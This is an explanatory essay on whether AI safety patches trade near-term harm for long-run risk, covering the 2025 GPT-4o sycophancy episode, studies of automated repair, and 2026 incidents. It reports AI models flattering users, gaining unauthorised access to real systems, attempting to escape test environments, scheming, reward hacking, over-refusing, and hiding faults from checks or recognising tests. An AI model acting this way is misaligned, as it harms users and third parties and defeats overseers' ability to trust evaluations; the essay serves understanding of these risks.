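# Near-term patches and long-run risk in AI safety

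## What a patch is, and how it can shift risk to a later date

In AI safety, a patch is a change meant to stop a failure that people have already observed in an AI system, whether or not anyone knows its cause. The term comes from software engineering, where developers release small repairs between major versions of a program. A patch lowers near-term harm, which is the damage expected from AI systems as people use them now. Long-run risk is the damage expected from later systems, which may be more capable or more widely used, and at worst includes human extinction. A patch that reduces near-term harm may leave long-run risk unchanged, hide it, or increase it. Most patches don't increase it and are clearly worth having, but it is hard to specify the conditions under which a patch is not worth having.

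### The sycophancy episode of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default language model in its chatbot, ChatGPT. Complaints began at once. The New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a user who asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. The chatbot replied that it had potential. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or praising them at the expense of sound judgment. According to OpenAI's postmortem of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, so the problem was a matter of safety as well as taste.

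OpenAI trains its chat models in stages. A base model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as ideal answers written by people. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a reward signal scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI uses several reward signals at once (whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether users like it), and their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves.

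The April update added a new signal built from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes the thumbs feedback probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a post of 29 April 2025, explains that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

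The update had done well in OpenAI's tests before release. The company's offline evaluations run a model on fixed sets of messages, called benchmarks when researchers use them to compare models, and score the answers. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users. They preferred its answers and, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, were more likely to come back to it daily. The company also red-teams its most advanced models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines red-teaming as a systematic search for vulnerabilities and potential for misuse, often using inputs that bring out bad behaviour. But nothing in the release process measured sycophancy. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried the model by hand and said it felt off. OpenAI released it anyway, and a week later called that the wrong decision.

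OpenAI's first and easiest remedy, late on Sunday 27 April, was to rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation. The programmer Simon Willison compared leaked copies of the two versions on his blog (Willison, 2025). The old prompt told the model to match the user's "vibe", and the new one told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the old wording had not caused the trouble, though Willison had at first, understandably, concluded that it had. The new prompt was a stopgap while the company withdrew the updated model.

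That rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours. It removed everything the update had added, but it restored a version from late March, known inside the company as GG. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because it did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. The rollback ended the worst of the behaviour, but hundreds of millions of people were still exposed to some of it. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; three of those people died. They do not break the cases down by model version, so it is unclear how many a fuller repair in April would have prevented.

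Over the following months, OpenAI changed its testing and then its training. It committed to adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process, to letting behavioural problems, such as those involving deception or personality, block a launch even when A/B results look good, to giving more weight to manual testing, and in some cases to letting users who want to give feedback try models early. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which accompanied the next major model in August, notes that system prompts are easy to modify but have "a more limited impact" on a model's output than further training does. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal.

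On OpenAI's offline test, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for the version that writes a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning written before the answer that developers can monitor. In early measurements on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. These are OpenAI's own figures. The traffic figures are the better evidence because the offline test drew on the same kind of conversation as the training signal. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* describes a further update on 3 October 2025, developed with more than 170 mental health experts, which the company says cut inadequate responses to people in distress by 65–80%.

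Many users found GPT-5 cold. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot behaviour, reports that Altman responded by announcing that GPT-4o would return immediately for paying users. A repair made only in a new model protects only the people who use that model.

### Patches and root-cause fixes

A root-cause fix removes what produced a failure, so related failures stop too. By that standard, the prompt edit of 27 April was a patch. The rollback removed the cause of the latest worsening but left whatever had made the March version sycophantic. The retraining of GPT-5 went deeper, but it penalised a behaviour that OpenAI had learned to measure, and it is not clear that this removes the source. According to Fortune (2025), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought that nobody could yet fully solve the problem.

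A failure can be repaired at several levels. In an example from the online essay *Duct Tape security*, screw number 8463 fails in some structure. An engineer can reinforce the screw. She can also fix the bug in the simulation that passed the screw as sound, then reinforce every part that now falls short. Or she can ask why a single bug was able to do so much damage and add independent checks, or ask why the firm had such an unsafe design process at all. One can always ask "why" again, so there may be no single objective root cause. The essay therefore criticises only repairs at the wrong level, meaning those so narrow that something else will obviously go wrong, or those made when a deeper repair would have taken little more effort. Probably the most useful advice comes from a commenter, who suggests reinforcing the screw today, fixing the simulation this week, and improving the method of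 modelling over the next few months. On that schedule, the patch doesn't take the place of the deeper repairs. OpenAI worked in roughly this order in 2025.

Sycophancy adds a further complication, because its root may be worth keeping. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that models defer to mistaken users largely because they misapply a useful ability, revising an answer in light of new information. On this view, the usual explanation, that models learn to seek approval, puts too much weight on the user. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad gave four current models multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, added a claim in favour of a wrong answer, and varied who had supposedly made it. The models followed the claim far more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source than when it came from the user. Telling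 a model that only a private grader would see its answer made little difference, which is hard to explain if the model was seeking the user's approval.

If they are right, removing the root cause has a drawback. When Shapira and colleagues applied simple anti-sycophancy prompts, models also became less willing to accept correction from reliable sources, and the two drops were closely correlated (0.87 in the current models). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went along with the user's suggestion far less often than its sibling Claude Sonnet 5 (21% against 78%), but it also accepted warranted corrections from credible sources far less often (27% against 98%). This work concerns factual questions, while OpenAI's trouble in April 2025 was more a matter of flattery, so it does not settle what went wrong there. It is still evidence against assuming that a deeper repair is always better.

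A patch can have side effects, and *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) measured one. Its benchmark puts a model through a ten-turn conversation with a simulated user who pushes back, and it scores sycophancy separately from coldness, defined as ignoring or dismissing what the user has shared about their feelings or situation. The patch was a system prompt telling the model to put accuracy first. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, sycophancy failures fell from 27.4% of test conversations to 3.1%, while coldness failures rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. A test of sycophancy alone would have shown only the improvement. Another prompt, which asked for warmth as well as accuracy, reduced sycophancy failures to 8.2% without making the model any colder than before, but it was tuned against the benchmark's own scoring rules, and *FIGS* does not present it as an independent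 test. Coldness of this kind is a near-term side effect that appears in the same conversation as the benefit, so anyone who tests for it can find it before release.

Patches can also be good engineering. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to fix the known safety gaps that customers are left with between major model versions, which come out only once or twice a year. The patch is a short string of numbers, equivalent to 50 words or word-pieces, that a customer places in front of every input. Training sets these numbers to move the old model's answers towards those of a safer one, without changing the old model itself. For Meta's Llama 2, the patch adds 0.003% to the number of parameters. The patch brought the old model close to the safer one on toxic language and gender bias, while a written instruction to be safe or fair did little. A vendor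 who has such a patch but withholds it until the next major version is accepting harm for no obvious gain.

### Expected loss over two periods

Splitting risk into likelihood and damage makes it easier to compare the harm a patch prevents now with the harm it might lead to later. Likelihood is the probability that a failure happens in a given period, and damage is how much is lost if it does. Damage depends on exposure, the number of people or systems the failure would reach. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025 and 800 million by the time of the New York Times investigation in November, so a flaw that harmed the same fraction of users in both months would have harmed 1.6 times as many people in November.

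Take two periods, now and later, with likelihoods p1 and p2 and damages D1 and D2. Then

expected loss = p1 × D1 + p2 × D2

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a failure today has a 20% chance of happening and would do 10 units of damage, while a later failure has a 1% chance and would do 1,000 units. A patch that cuts the chance of a failure today to 5% reduces expected damage by 15% of 10, or 1.5 units. If the chance of the later failure stays at 1%, the patch is a net gain. If the patch raises that chance to 1.2%, expected later damage grows by 0.2% of 1,000, or 2 units, and the patch does more harm than good.

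| Invented example | Loss now | Loss later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 2.0 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| Patch, p2 stays at 1% | 0.5 | 10.0 | 10.5 |
| Patch, p2 rises to 1.15% | 0.5 | 11.5 | 12.0 |
| Patch, p2 rises to 1.2% | 0.5 | 12.0 | 12.5 |

The rise in likelihood that cancels the patch's benefit is the saving divided by the later damage, which is 1.5 / 1,000, or 0.15 percentage points. This break-even rise shrinks as the later damage grows. If the later damage (D2) were 100,000, the break-even rise would be 0.0015 percentage points.

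A patch can also do harm by raising D2, if it leads people to rely on the system more. In the same invented example, raising D2 from 1,000 to 1,150 while p2 stays at 1% cancels the patch's whole saving of 1.5 units. The effects of raising p2 and D2 multiply. Raising either one by a tenth adds 1 unit of expected damage, which is less than the saving, but raising both by a tenth adds 2.1 units, which is more.

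Most patches raise none of the later terms in this arithmetic, so it is not a case against patches. OpenAI still went ahead with the rollback and the retraining after its prompt edit of April 2025, and the embarrassment of that week made the company speed up its work on sycophancy tests. Some patches lower the later terms too, since a repair that carries over to the next model also reduces risk there. For a patch to do more harm than good, something specific has to connect it to the later loss. It might hold only in the situations where its developers tested it, remove a sign that would have warned them of a deeper fault, or lead them to deploy sooner or more boldly. It might also let them put off more demanding repairs (safety debt) or rely on safeguards that all fail together. Some people argue that a patch can also prevent the small accidents that would have kept the eventual one from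 being so large.

One half of the sum is easier to fill in than the other. OpenAI could measure the fall in sycophancy on live traffic within weeks, but nobody can measure a change of 0.15 percentage points in the likelihood of a failure that has never happened, in a system that doesn't exist yet. Formal methods of comparison do not remove that difficulty, so in practice people arguing over a patch mostly disagree about whether one of those connections exists and how strong it would have to be.

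## Fixes that hold only where they were tested

A patch can fail later because it works only in the situations where its developers tested it. This is a particular risk when they patch a model by training it further. Someone finds a failure, such as a chatbot dropping a correct answer as soon as the user objects. The developers collect or generate prompts that trigger the failure and pair each with the answer they wanted. They fine-tune the model on these pairs, usually mixed with ordinary material so that it keeps its other skills, and rerun the benchmark. If the failure rate has dropped far enough and nothing else has obviously broken, they release the new version.

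Many different lessons can fit the same examples. Suppose every training prompt contains the words "I think the answer is", followed by something false. Training could teach the model to weigh the user's claim against what it knows, or to disregard whatever follows those words. A model that learned either lesson would answer perfectly on the training prompts and on any benchmark built the same way. But disregarding what follows those words doesn't help when a user writes "my professor told me" instead, and it does damage when the user is right. Training rewards both lessons equally, so which one the model learns depends on things like its starting point and the variety of the examples.

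Suppose that a share q of the situations in which people use the model resembles the tests. After the patch,

overall failure rate = q × (rate where tested) + (1 − q) × (rate elsewhere)

In a hypothetical example, a model fails 40% of the time in all situations before a patch. Afterwards, it fails 4% of the time in situations like the tests and 36% of the time elsewhere. If 90% of use resembles the tests, users meet a failure rate of 7.2%. If only 30% does, they meet a rate of 26.4%, though the benchmark failure rate is 4% in both cases. As people find new uses for the model and give it longer tasks, the share of use that resembles the tests will tend to fall, and users will see the failure more often again.

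Even so, 26.4% is better than 40%. A narrow patch does more harm than good only if it makes the model worse outside the tests, or if people rely on the 4% figure. Experiments can measure how narrow such patches usually are and whether they do damage elsewhere.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

In the August 2026 study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents the whole job of finding and testing fixes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supported the work through its fellowship programme. The researchers chose ten well-studied failures and, for each one, a small open model (2 to 7 billion parameters) that clearly showed it. Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train the model for about 30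 minutes on a single graphics processor, and share its score with the other four. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a monitor read their code before every run.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks for the agents to improve on. For every benchmark the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the training had closed:

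gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.40 to 0.85 has closed 75% of the gap (0.45 / 0.60). The study combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the fractions and then takes the root. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third gets an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero. The geometric mean therefore penalises narrow improvements, at least among the listed benchmarks.

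| Failure | Gap closed on the agents' benchmarks | Size of the larger model in the follow-up test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | 96% | 2 times |
| Deception | 82% | 4.5 times |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | 2 times |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into harmful help) | 67% | 1.8 times |
| Social bias | 60% | 2 times |
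| Privacy violation | 57% | 3.7 times |
| Power seeking | 41% | 4.7 times |
| Hallucination | 40% | 2.7 times |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | 2 times |
| Sycophancy | 26% | 2 times |

The researchers then tested the methods on benchmarks that the agents had not worked on, one for each failure. The agents' top method beat the untrained model on all ten. The methods also produced gains on larger models. Anthropic's summary of the study gives the size difference as up to 4.7 times, which is the ratio for power seeking, while the chart at the head of the paper shows the ratio for deception, 4.5. In each case the researchers trained the larger model afresh with the same method, so a developer would still have to apply the method to each new model.

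This is good evidence against the view that patches made by further training are always superficial. But the held-out tests were fairly close to the originals. Chen and colleagues required each one to test the same mechanism as the benchmarks the agents had worked on, because a repair for one mechanism might not carry over to another. They give the example of deception, where lying under pressure differs from lying on instruction. The repair for deception addressed lying under pressure, and the held-out test measured the same behavior in a new setting. For power seeking, the held-out test was a set of unseen games from a benchmark the agents had already used.

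Petri, an open-source auditing tool, gives a harder test. One model plays the user and invents a new scenario meant to bring out the failure, and a judge model scores the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. The researchers used Petri only for the final check. The repaired models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure and at almost every length of conversation, but the size of the improvement varied a lot. The methods for deception and prompt injection closed about the same share of the benchmark gap, 82% and 79%, but in three-turn audits the prompt injection score fell from 8.7 to 2.1, while the deception score fell only from 7.5 to 5.7.

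For these two failures the researchers also audited weaker methods from the agents' leaderboard. On deception, a mid-ranked method scored 5.4 in the audit, no worse than the winner's 5.7, so the audit detected no benefit from the winner's higher benchmark score. Chen and colleagues offer three possible explanations but don't choose among them: there may be nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, models this small may be close to the safest behaviour they can manage, or further gains may be too gradual to show in four data points. A method at the bottom of the ranking made slight progress on the benchmarks but left the model more deceptive in the audit than it had been with no training (8.1 against 7.5).

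### What happens with only one benchmark

The clearest example of a narrow fix comes from an experiment in the same study's appendix. The researchers had a team of agents work on prompt injection, with a single benchmark to improve. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed 2.0% and −11.9% on two other prompt-injection benchmarks, where the negative figure means the model got worse, but 69.4% on a third unseen benchmark. If the researchers had checked only that third one, they would have concluded that the fix was general.

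Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with jailbreaks on a larger scale, with three teams of eight agents and a different benchmark for each team. The agents trained and scored 453 methods. All three teams made progress on their own benchmark, but when the researchers tested each team's best method on three benchmarks it had not been developed on, the average change in score was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that it is hard to predict which benchmark will lead to methods that generalize, so agents should work on as many as possible. That seems right, but it helps only with failures that already have several benchmarks.

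A similar reservation applies to side effects. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents found repairs for all ten failures "without degrading capabilities". Chen and colleagues tested three capabilities (general knowledge, school mathematics and following precise instructions) and rejected any method that caused a statistically significant drop. Scores for following instructions still fell in all ten cases, and in five of them by between 9.5 and 12 points. The samples were so small that the check could detect only drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that nothing has changed.

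The comparison with human researchers matters less for how long a patch lasts, though it has attracted attention. Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to devise a method, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the humans had attempted. Anthropic's chart for deception shows 85% for the agents and 20% for the humans, but the human figure is the average of six proposals, while the agents' figure is for their best methods. Against the best human proposal, the agents' lead was about 20%. The humans also had no chance to test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which were bound to score well by luck. The difference in cost does matter. An agent costs about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150, and if repairs become that cheap, the shortage will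 be of good tests.

In a final trial, agents running Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. (Alignment training is meant to make a model act as its developers and users intend.) In about 60 hours, the agents closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the fully trained, released Opus 4.8. The result is impressive, but this time the agents were training towards the Petri score itself, so the score is not an independent check, as it was for the small models.

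Chen and colleagues did not test whether any of these gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Developers train their models this way a lot, and it can undo what a model learned earlier, as OpenAI's new reward signal apparently did in April 2025. A patch that worked when tested may stop working after the next round of training, and nobody will find out unless they run the test again.

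### A3 and policy patches

A smaller system from March 2026 shows how much depends on who writes the test. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that starts from a single example of bad behaviour. The agent forms hypotheses about what kinds of prompt cause the failure, generates 20 harmful and 20 harmless prompts for each, and checks how often the model fails before forming new hypotheses. It then sets aside the hypotheses least like the rest as a final test and trains the model on most of the others. The harmless prompts are meant to stop the model from overreacting. For sycophancy, they are conversations in which the user is right to object.

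On A3's own final test, the repaired model, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, gave in to mistaken users 5.3% of the time and wrongly resisted correct ones 1.1% of the time. On a sycophancy benchmark built by other researchers, its failure rate fell from 68.0% to 42.0%. That drop is worthwhile, but 42.0% is still far above 5.3%, even allowing for the two tests scoring answers differently. The prompts in the final test were new to the model, but the same agent had written them, based on the same assumptions about what sycophancy looks like. Zhang and colleagues also trained the same model on an existing anti-sycophancy dataset, which made sycophancy worse on both their own tests and the outside benchmark.

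The method did not carry over well to a second model either. Meta's Llama 3.1 lost general skills so easily during the repair that the agent spent 85% of its training budget protecting them, and the rate of sycophantic failures fell by only a little over two percentage points. Zhang and colleagues advise developers to include the safety examples in the model's main training instead of adding them afterwards. This is sensible, but the fix would have to wait for the next version of the model, so it would not help people using the current one.

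The learned prefix of Arif and colleagues, which a customer places in front of every input, is a more modest repair and in some ways a more predictable one. Its developers first train it to imitate a safer model. They then train it on pairs of answers, one from the safer model and one from the model being repaired, to prefer the safer answer, discarding any pair in which that answer is still harmful. A prefix trained on one collection of toxic prompts also reduced toxic answers to a separate collection. The prefix needs about 200 times fewer parameters than LoRA, a common method of efficient fine-tuning, and a customer who finds a side effect can remove the prefix. It can spread a known repair to older models, but only if someone already has a model without the fault.

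### The cyber-evaluation incidents of 2026

All the experiments so far concern failures that researchers chose in advance, mostly in small models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) instead covers failures in the company's own products. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during tests of their hacking skills. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic identifies two faults in their behaviour: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when this could do harm.

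Anthropic had described milder forms of both faults in earlier reports on its models, but it had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no legitimate solution. It had no warning of misconduct this severe from its audits before release. As in the formula at the start of this section, the developers knew about the failure and had some idea of how often it happened in the situations they tested, but the rate elsewhere was much higher.

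Anthropic then built simulated replicas of the situation and ran its models through them. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Two later models did much better, with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, but three models older than Mythos 5 scored between 21% and 27%. Mythos 5 looks like an outlier on this test, and its successors are roughly back at the level of the earlier models. The later models do stand out on a second replica, which measured how often models tried to break out of a simulated test environment. Opus 5 tried in 15% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none, compared with 59% for Mythos 5. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its production models across all the replicas, although its chart for this one shows the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 70%.

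There are good reasons to doubt that any of these percentages carry over to real use. The auditing model actively tries to provoke misconduct, which probably raises the rates. Nobody knows how often an impossible task and unclear permission occur together outside a test. And in every run where a model did serious harm, it treated the situation as fake in some way in its written reasoning, which was correct because the situation was a replica. The percentages are less worrying if a model does harm only because it has noticed that it is being tested, and if it can tell tests from real use. But in the original incidents, Mythos 5 apparently could not tell the difference, or did not let the evidence affect what it did.

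Training may have taught this habit. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and justified it by claiming that the website or application it was using was only a mock-up. The claim was correct each time, because the training tasks used mock-ups. Anthropic suggests that its models may tend to assume they are in a simulation when they are unsure, because so much of their training takes place in simulations. If so, the models again learned a narrow lesson, one that held throughout training but was false when it mattered. The evidence is only suggestive, since the habit became less common as Mythos 5's training went on, and Anthropic found no definitive root cause.

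Anthropic did find one decision that it now calls a mistake. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them on tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks that gave a reward only for accepting failure. Weak evidence suggested that these tasks made the model lazy, and employees found the version trained without them much more usable, so Anthropic released that one. Later it went back to a point midway through the training and continued with more of these tasks. The average score on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The released Mythos 5, which had started from the same point, reached 4.1.

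That experiment and the record of other Claude models are also the best argument against too much pessimism about patches. Biased reasoning had been declining across Anthropic's models before anyone there was tracking it closely. The company had not targeted it, but had been removing faulty training tasks and adding varied ones about limits. On this evidence, a broad change in training is much more likely than a narrow repair aimed at one benchmark to reduce failures that nobody has listed.

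Most of this is a company's account of its own models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate the incidents independently, with access to transcripts and staff. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a METR document dated 20 October, is separate from that investigation. The reviewers relied solely on an internal Anthropic report from August and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but removed nothing.

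The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has looked into a separate incident from July, also involving Mythos 5. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that AISI found the model carried on even when told that its target was a real person with no part in the test. In its September assessment, Anthropic had reported that Mythos 5 stopped once it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. That finding came from replays of one incident and does not seem to have held in the other. When Anthropic replayed the July incident from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models, which again makes Mythos 5 look unusual.

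### When a narrow repair changes too much

A lesson can also be too broad. The most visible example is over-refusal, in which a model trained to refuse harmful requests also refuses harmless ones. In the single-benchmark jailbreak experiment, Chen and colleagues required the repaired model to still answer at least 58% of a set of harmless requests. On one of the benchmarks, the methods that failed this requirement closed 95.2% of the safety gap, compared with 43.1% for those that met it. After one method was applied, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests. A model that refuses everything gets full marks on a benchmark made up only of harmful prompts. Over-refusal is a nuisance and sometimes worse, but users notice it at once, and developers can test for it with ordinary questions.

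Emergent misalignment is harder to spot. The term comes from Betley and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and did not mention the flaws. The resulting model also misbehaved on questions unrelated to programming, giving malicious advice and writing that AI should enslave humans. It misbehaved in about a fifth of its answers to a chosen set of these questions. The effect disappeared when the researchers kept the code the same but changed the training requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. So the model seems to have learned something about the sort of assistant that would write insecure code without being asked.

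Ordinary training tasks can contain flaws, and a model rewarded for exploiting them may learn to misbehave in other situations too. Anthropic tested this with a simplified simulation of an attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. None of Anthropic's eight production models carried out the attack, but a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 deliberately trained in environments that encourage reward hacking did so in 38% of runs. The sample was small (the margin of error runs from about 26% to 52%), and Anthropic made the attack easy on purpose, to measure willingness rather than skill. Still, the difference between 38% and zero is unlikely to be due to chance. Someone who patches a model with hastily built training tasks could therefore introduce a fault in a very different area from the one they are repairing.

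Inoculation prompting is an attempt to limit what a model learns from flawed examples. The developer adds an instruction to each training prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then removes the instruction after training. In a toy example from Tan and colleagues (2025), all the training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. When the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" came before each one, the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed. This is probably because the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training changes the model's general habits less. Betley and colleagues' security class probably worked in much the same way. Tan and colleagues found that the technique also reduced emergent misalignment. Its use as a safeguard for patches is limited because a developer has to know which unwanted behaviour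 the training examples contain before she can write an instruction that asks for it.

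## Fixes that remove the warning sign

Developers usually learn of a fault through a check, such as a benchmark, an audit or a monitor that reads the model's chain of thought. If the check flags a model, they can train the model until it passes. The training may remove the fault, or only the part that the check can detect. The check gives the same result either way, so a pass is weaker evidence after this training than before.

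### Discarding a model or retraining it

How much weaker the evidence becomes depends on how often the training really works. In an invented example, a developer has 100 models, 20 of them faulty. Her check flags 16 of the faulty models (80%) and, by mistake, 4 of the sound ones (5%). If she discards all 20 flagged models, 4 of the remaining 80 are faulty, or 5%.

Now suppose she retrains the flagged models until they pass, and the training repairs half of the 16 faulty ones. The other 8 keep the fault but no longer trigger the check. All 100 models now pass, but 12 are still faulty: these 8 and the 4 that the check missed at the start.

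| Invented example | Models kept | Faulty models | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Discard flagged models | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| Retrain, half truly repaired | 100 | 12 | 12% |
| Retrain, 94% truly repaired | 100 | 5 | 5% |

If r is the share of flagged faulty models that the retraining truly repairs, then

share faulty after retraining = 20% × (1 − 0.8 × r)

This comes to 5% only when r is 15/16, or about 94%. Retraining is still much better than doing nothing, since even a repair rate of one half brings the share of faulty models down from 20% to 12%. But continuing to treat a pass as meaning a 5% chance of a fault would be a mistake. Keeping a record of which models the check flagged also helps. In the example, 8 of the 20 retrained models (40%) are faulty, compared with 4 of the other 80 (5%), and the final test results alone would not show this difference.

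A company normally has one flagship model, not a hundred, so the percentages describe how confident it should be in that model. Discarding it means going back to an earlier point in training and trying again, which is expensive. Whether retraining can come close to 94% depends on the fault, because some faults, unlike mistakes in arithmetic, come with a tendency to hide them.

### The anti-scheming study

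The main example is training against scheming, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing some other agenda. This training might eliminate scheming or teach a model to conceal it better, and OpenAI acknowledges that "both outcomes look the same from the outside". The company found no evidence that its deployed models could suddenly begin scheming in seriously harmful ways. It conducted the study with Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for this kind of behaviour, to prepare for later models.

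The study measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. OpenAI trained versions of the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini to read a short set of principles and reason about them before acting. The principles forbid covert actions and strategic deception, require the model to report violations, and tell it to refuse and alert someone if it cannot comply. OpenAI worried that a model punished only for bad behaviour would learn to avoid getting caught. It hoped that a model reasoning from principles would apply them in new situations.

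The researchers tested this on 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. Different people had built these independently of the training environments, using different methods, so the held-out test was much more demanding than most patches get. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, about thirtyfold in each case, but rare, serious failures remained. On a separate set of conversations resembling ordinary ChatGPT use, deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI cautions that it measured the two sets differently and does not fully understand why the second improvement was smaller.

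One possible reason is that the models could tell when they were being tested. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed remarks about being evaluated from the models' chains of thought, and less common when they inserted such remarks. Awareness of testing also increased during the anti-scheming training. OpenAI concludes that this could explain some of the reduction in covert actions, but its account doesn't include an estimate of how much.

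The published figures allow a rough bound on the effect of test awareness. The rate of covert actions by o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%, so awareness could explain the whole fall only if it prevented about 97% of the covert actions the model would otherwise have taken. That would be a very large effect, and it would not explain the improvement on ordinary conversations unless the model took most of those for tests too. A real improvement therefore seems likely, but its size is uncertain. If awareness prevented no covert actions before training and 90% of those in the tests afterwards (an invented figure), the rate outside the tests would be 4%, ten times the measured rate, and training would have reduced covert actions threefold instead of thirtyfold.

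### Awareness of being tested

A model can become better at recognising tests even if nobody trains it on them. OpenAI saw models' awareness of being tested rise during ordinary reinforcement learning for capabilities, unrelated to scheming, and expected the trend to continue in more capable models. A test can therefore become less useful because the next model is more capable.

Awareness of being tested can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. In the replicas of the 2026 security incidents, it may have made Anthropic's models look more dangerous. A developer who knows only that a model recognised a test can't tell whether to correct the score up or down.

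In late September 2026 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines for what developers should document before continuing a large reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines advise developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set "specific blocking thresholds". This is sensible so long as developers don't respond to a high reading by training the model until the reading falls, because the model might then stop mentioning tests in its reasoning while still recognising them.

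Another response is to make tests more realistic. OpenAI reports that when it improved a model's results on evaluations based on real incidents, the model also behaved more safely in production.

### Models that aim only at passing checks

A model can undermine checks without a secret agenda. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, an essay by the AI safety group Redwood Research, uses the term fitness-seeking for motives centred on doing well in training and evaluation. A model with such motives might aim to get a high reward on its current task or to be deployed. According to the essay, current models show early signs of this when they write answers to match specific test cases or play down problems in their work.

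Patching a fitness-seeking model is difficult because training it on a check also teaches it what developers are checking. It improves on what they check and has no reason to improve anywhere else. In the essay's words, "you get exactly what you measure". This is tolerable when people can easily verify the work, as with a program that either runs or does not. Safety research is harder to verify, and a fitness-seeking model might produce research that looks sound but is not. Research into making AI more capable would suffer less, because it mostly consists of experiments with measurable results. Developers could then use these models to speed up AI progress while gaining false confidence in their safety plans.

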